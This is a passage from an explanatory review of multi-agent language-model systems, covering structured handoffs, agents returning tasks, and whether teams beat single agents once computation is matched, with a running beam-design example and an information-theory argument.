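Giving the agents a way to look up evidence made the largest difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven, assigning explicit roles or adding a hierarchy did not significantly reduce failures. In the beam example, a checker should therefore have the student's original request and the formula, not just the other agents' explanations. The result may not carry over fully to agents that pass along files and unfinished work, because Pitre and colleagues studied discussions.

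### Structured handoffs and returned tasks

A structured handoff is a message with required fields. For the beam, these might be the material, the load with its unit and the largest allowed movement. A simple program can then reject "Load: 20" because the unit is missing. It can't detect that "20 N" should have been 196 N, so the message should also include the original request.

*Maat* proposes fixed checks of this kind for missing fields and for details that change between one agent and the next. It matches them to several of Cemri and colleagues' failure types. This matching is an argument about what the checks should catch and doesn't measure whether they reduce wrong answers. Required formats can also cause failures. In one bug report that Rehman and colleagues collected, a manager agent sent structured data to a delegation tool that accepted only plain text.

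If the mechanics specialist could return an incomplete task, it could ask what the beam is made of. None of these studies tests the ability to return tasks by itself. The closest evidence is from EngiAgent, described earlier, whose coordinator solved more problems than a fixed sequence did by sending faults back to the agent that could fix them. Returning tasks also carries a risk. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents repeat a question after hearing that the information was unavailable, and in some growing teams these exchanges went on so long that the system never submitted an answer. An operator could limit each task to one return and then send the question to the user.

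The surest way to avoid handoff errors is to hand tasks over less often. Merging several agents into one, as in the tests described earlier, does this and also removes the risk that two of them do the same work.

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

A team's lead over a single agent may come only from extra computation. On *ST-Bench* (2026), a set of scientific data analysis tasks, the best team scored 32.0 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 11.0, but GPT-5 had only one turn. Much of the gap came from how often each system produced realistic numbers. When they did, the strongest teams and GPT-5 met roughly the same share of targets.

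Kim and colleagues limited each system's total number of steps and describe the token budgets as matched. But their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as a single agent, and hybrid teams nearly five times as many. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The teams' losses in Minecraft are more striking because they occurred despite the extra tokens.

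*PACE* (2026) collected 318 comparisons from five studies that tested teams of agents against both a single answer from one model and several independent answers from the same model. In 53 of them, the team beat the single answer but not the several answers. Even these comparisons did not confirm that both sides used the same total computation.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. The single agent and the teams had equal budgets for thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

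| Thinking budget | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 tokens | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |

The teams were ahead only at the smallest budget, which was too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it. Individual results varied; on one set of questions with a 500-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% as a sequence of agents. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to a Gemini model often shows much less thinking than its budget allows, while a team's several calls show more, so the single agent and the team may not have done the same amount of reasoning under the same limit.

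They explain the general result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the first agent knows about the task, and M the message it passes on. Because the agent writes M from C alone,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message that leaves out "aluminium" reveals less about the right thickness than the student's request did, and no message can reveal more. The theorem concerns the best possible use of C, however, so it does not rule out the practical benefit of starting from a short summary, mentioned earlier.

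Some comparisons that account for computation do favour teams. On MMLU-Pro, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debates and layered systems, where models build on earlier answers, gained more accuracy from a given amount of computation than a vote among one model's answers. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and proves them correct, splitting each proof into smaller goals for several agents. Giving more calls to one team worked better than running two separate copies, up to about 1,200 calls. When the agents worked in sequence, this held only up to about 22 calls. The test did not compare the team with a single agent, but it suggests that a team can make good use of many calls when its members share partial results.

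*BusMA* (2026) also found the largest benefits where agents could check intermediate steps. Its team of agents beat a single agent with the same tools by 5.8 points on average over 12 tasks. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, the team scored 96.5% and the single agent 78.0%. On visual puzzles, the team scored 3 points lower than the single agent. The extra messages may have given the team more computation, so communication itself probably added no more than the average gain.

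A team's remaining advantage therefore seems to depend on the task, and is most plausible when the parts are independent, when agents can verify one another's steps, or when the material is too long for one agent to use well. Tran and Kiela's theorem also doesn't rule out an advantage for a specialist with a better tool or more suitable training, because it can do more with the same information. If a router sends that specialist the student's whole request, M contains everything in C, and the theorem gives no reason to expect any loss.
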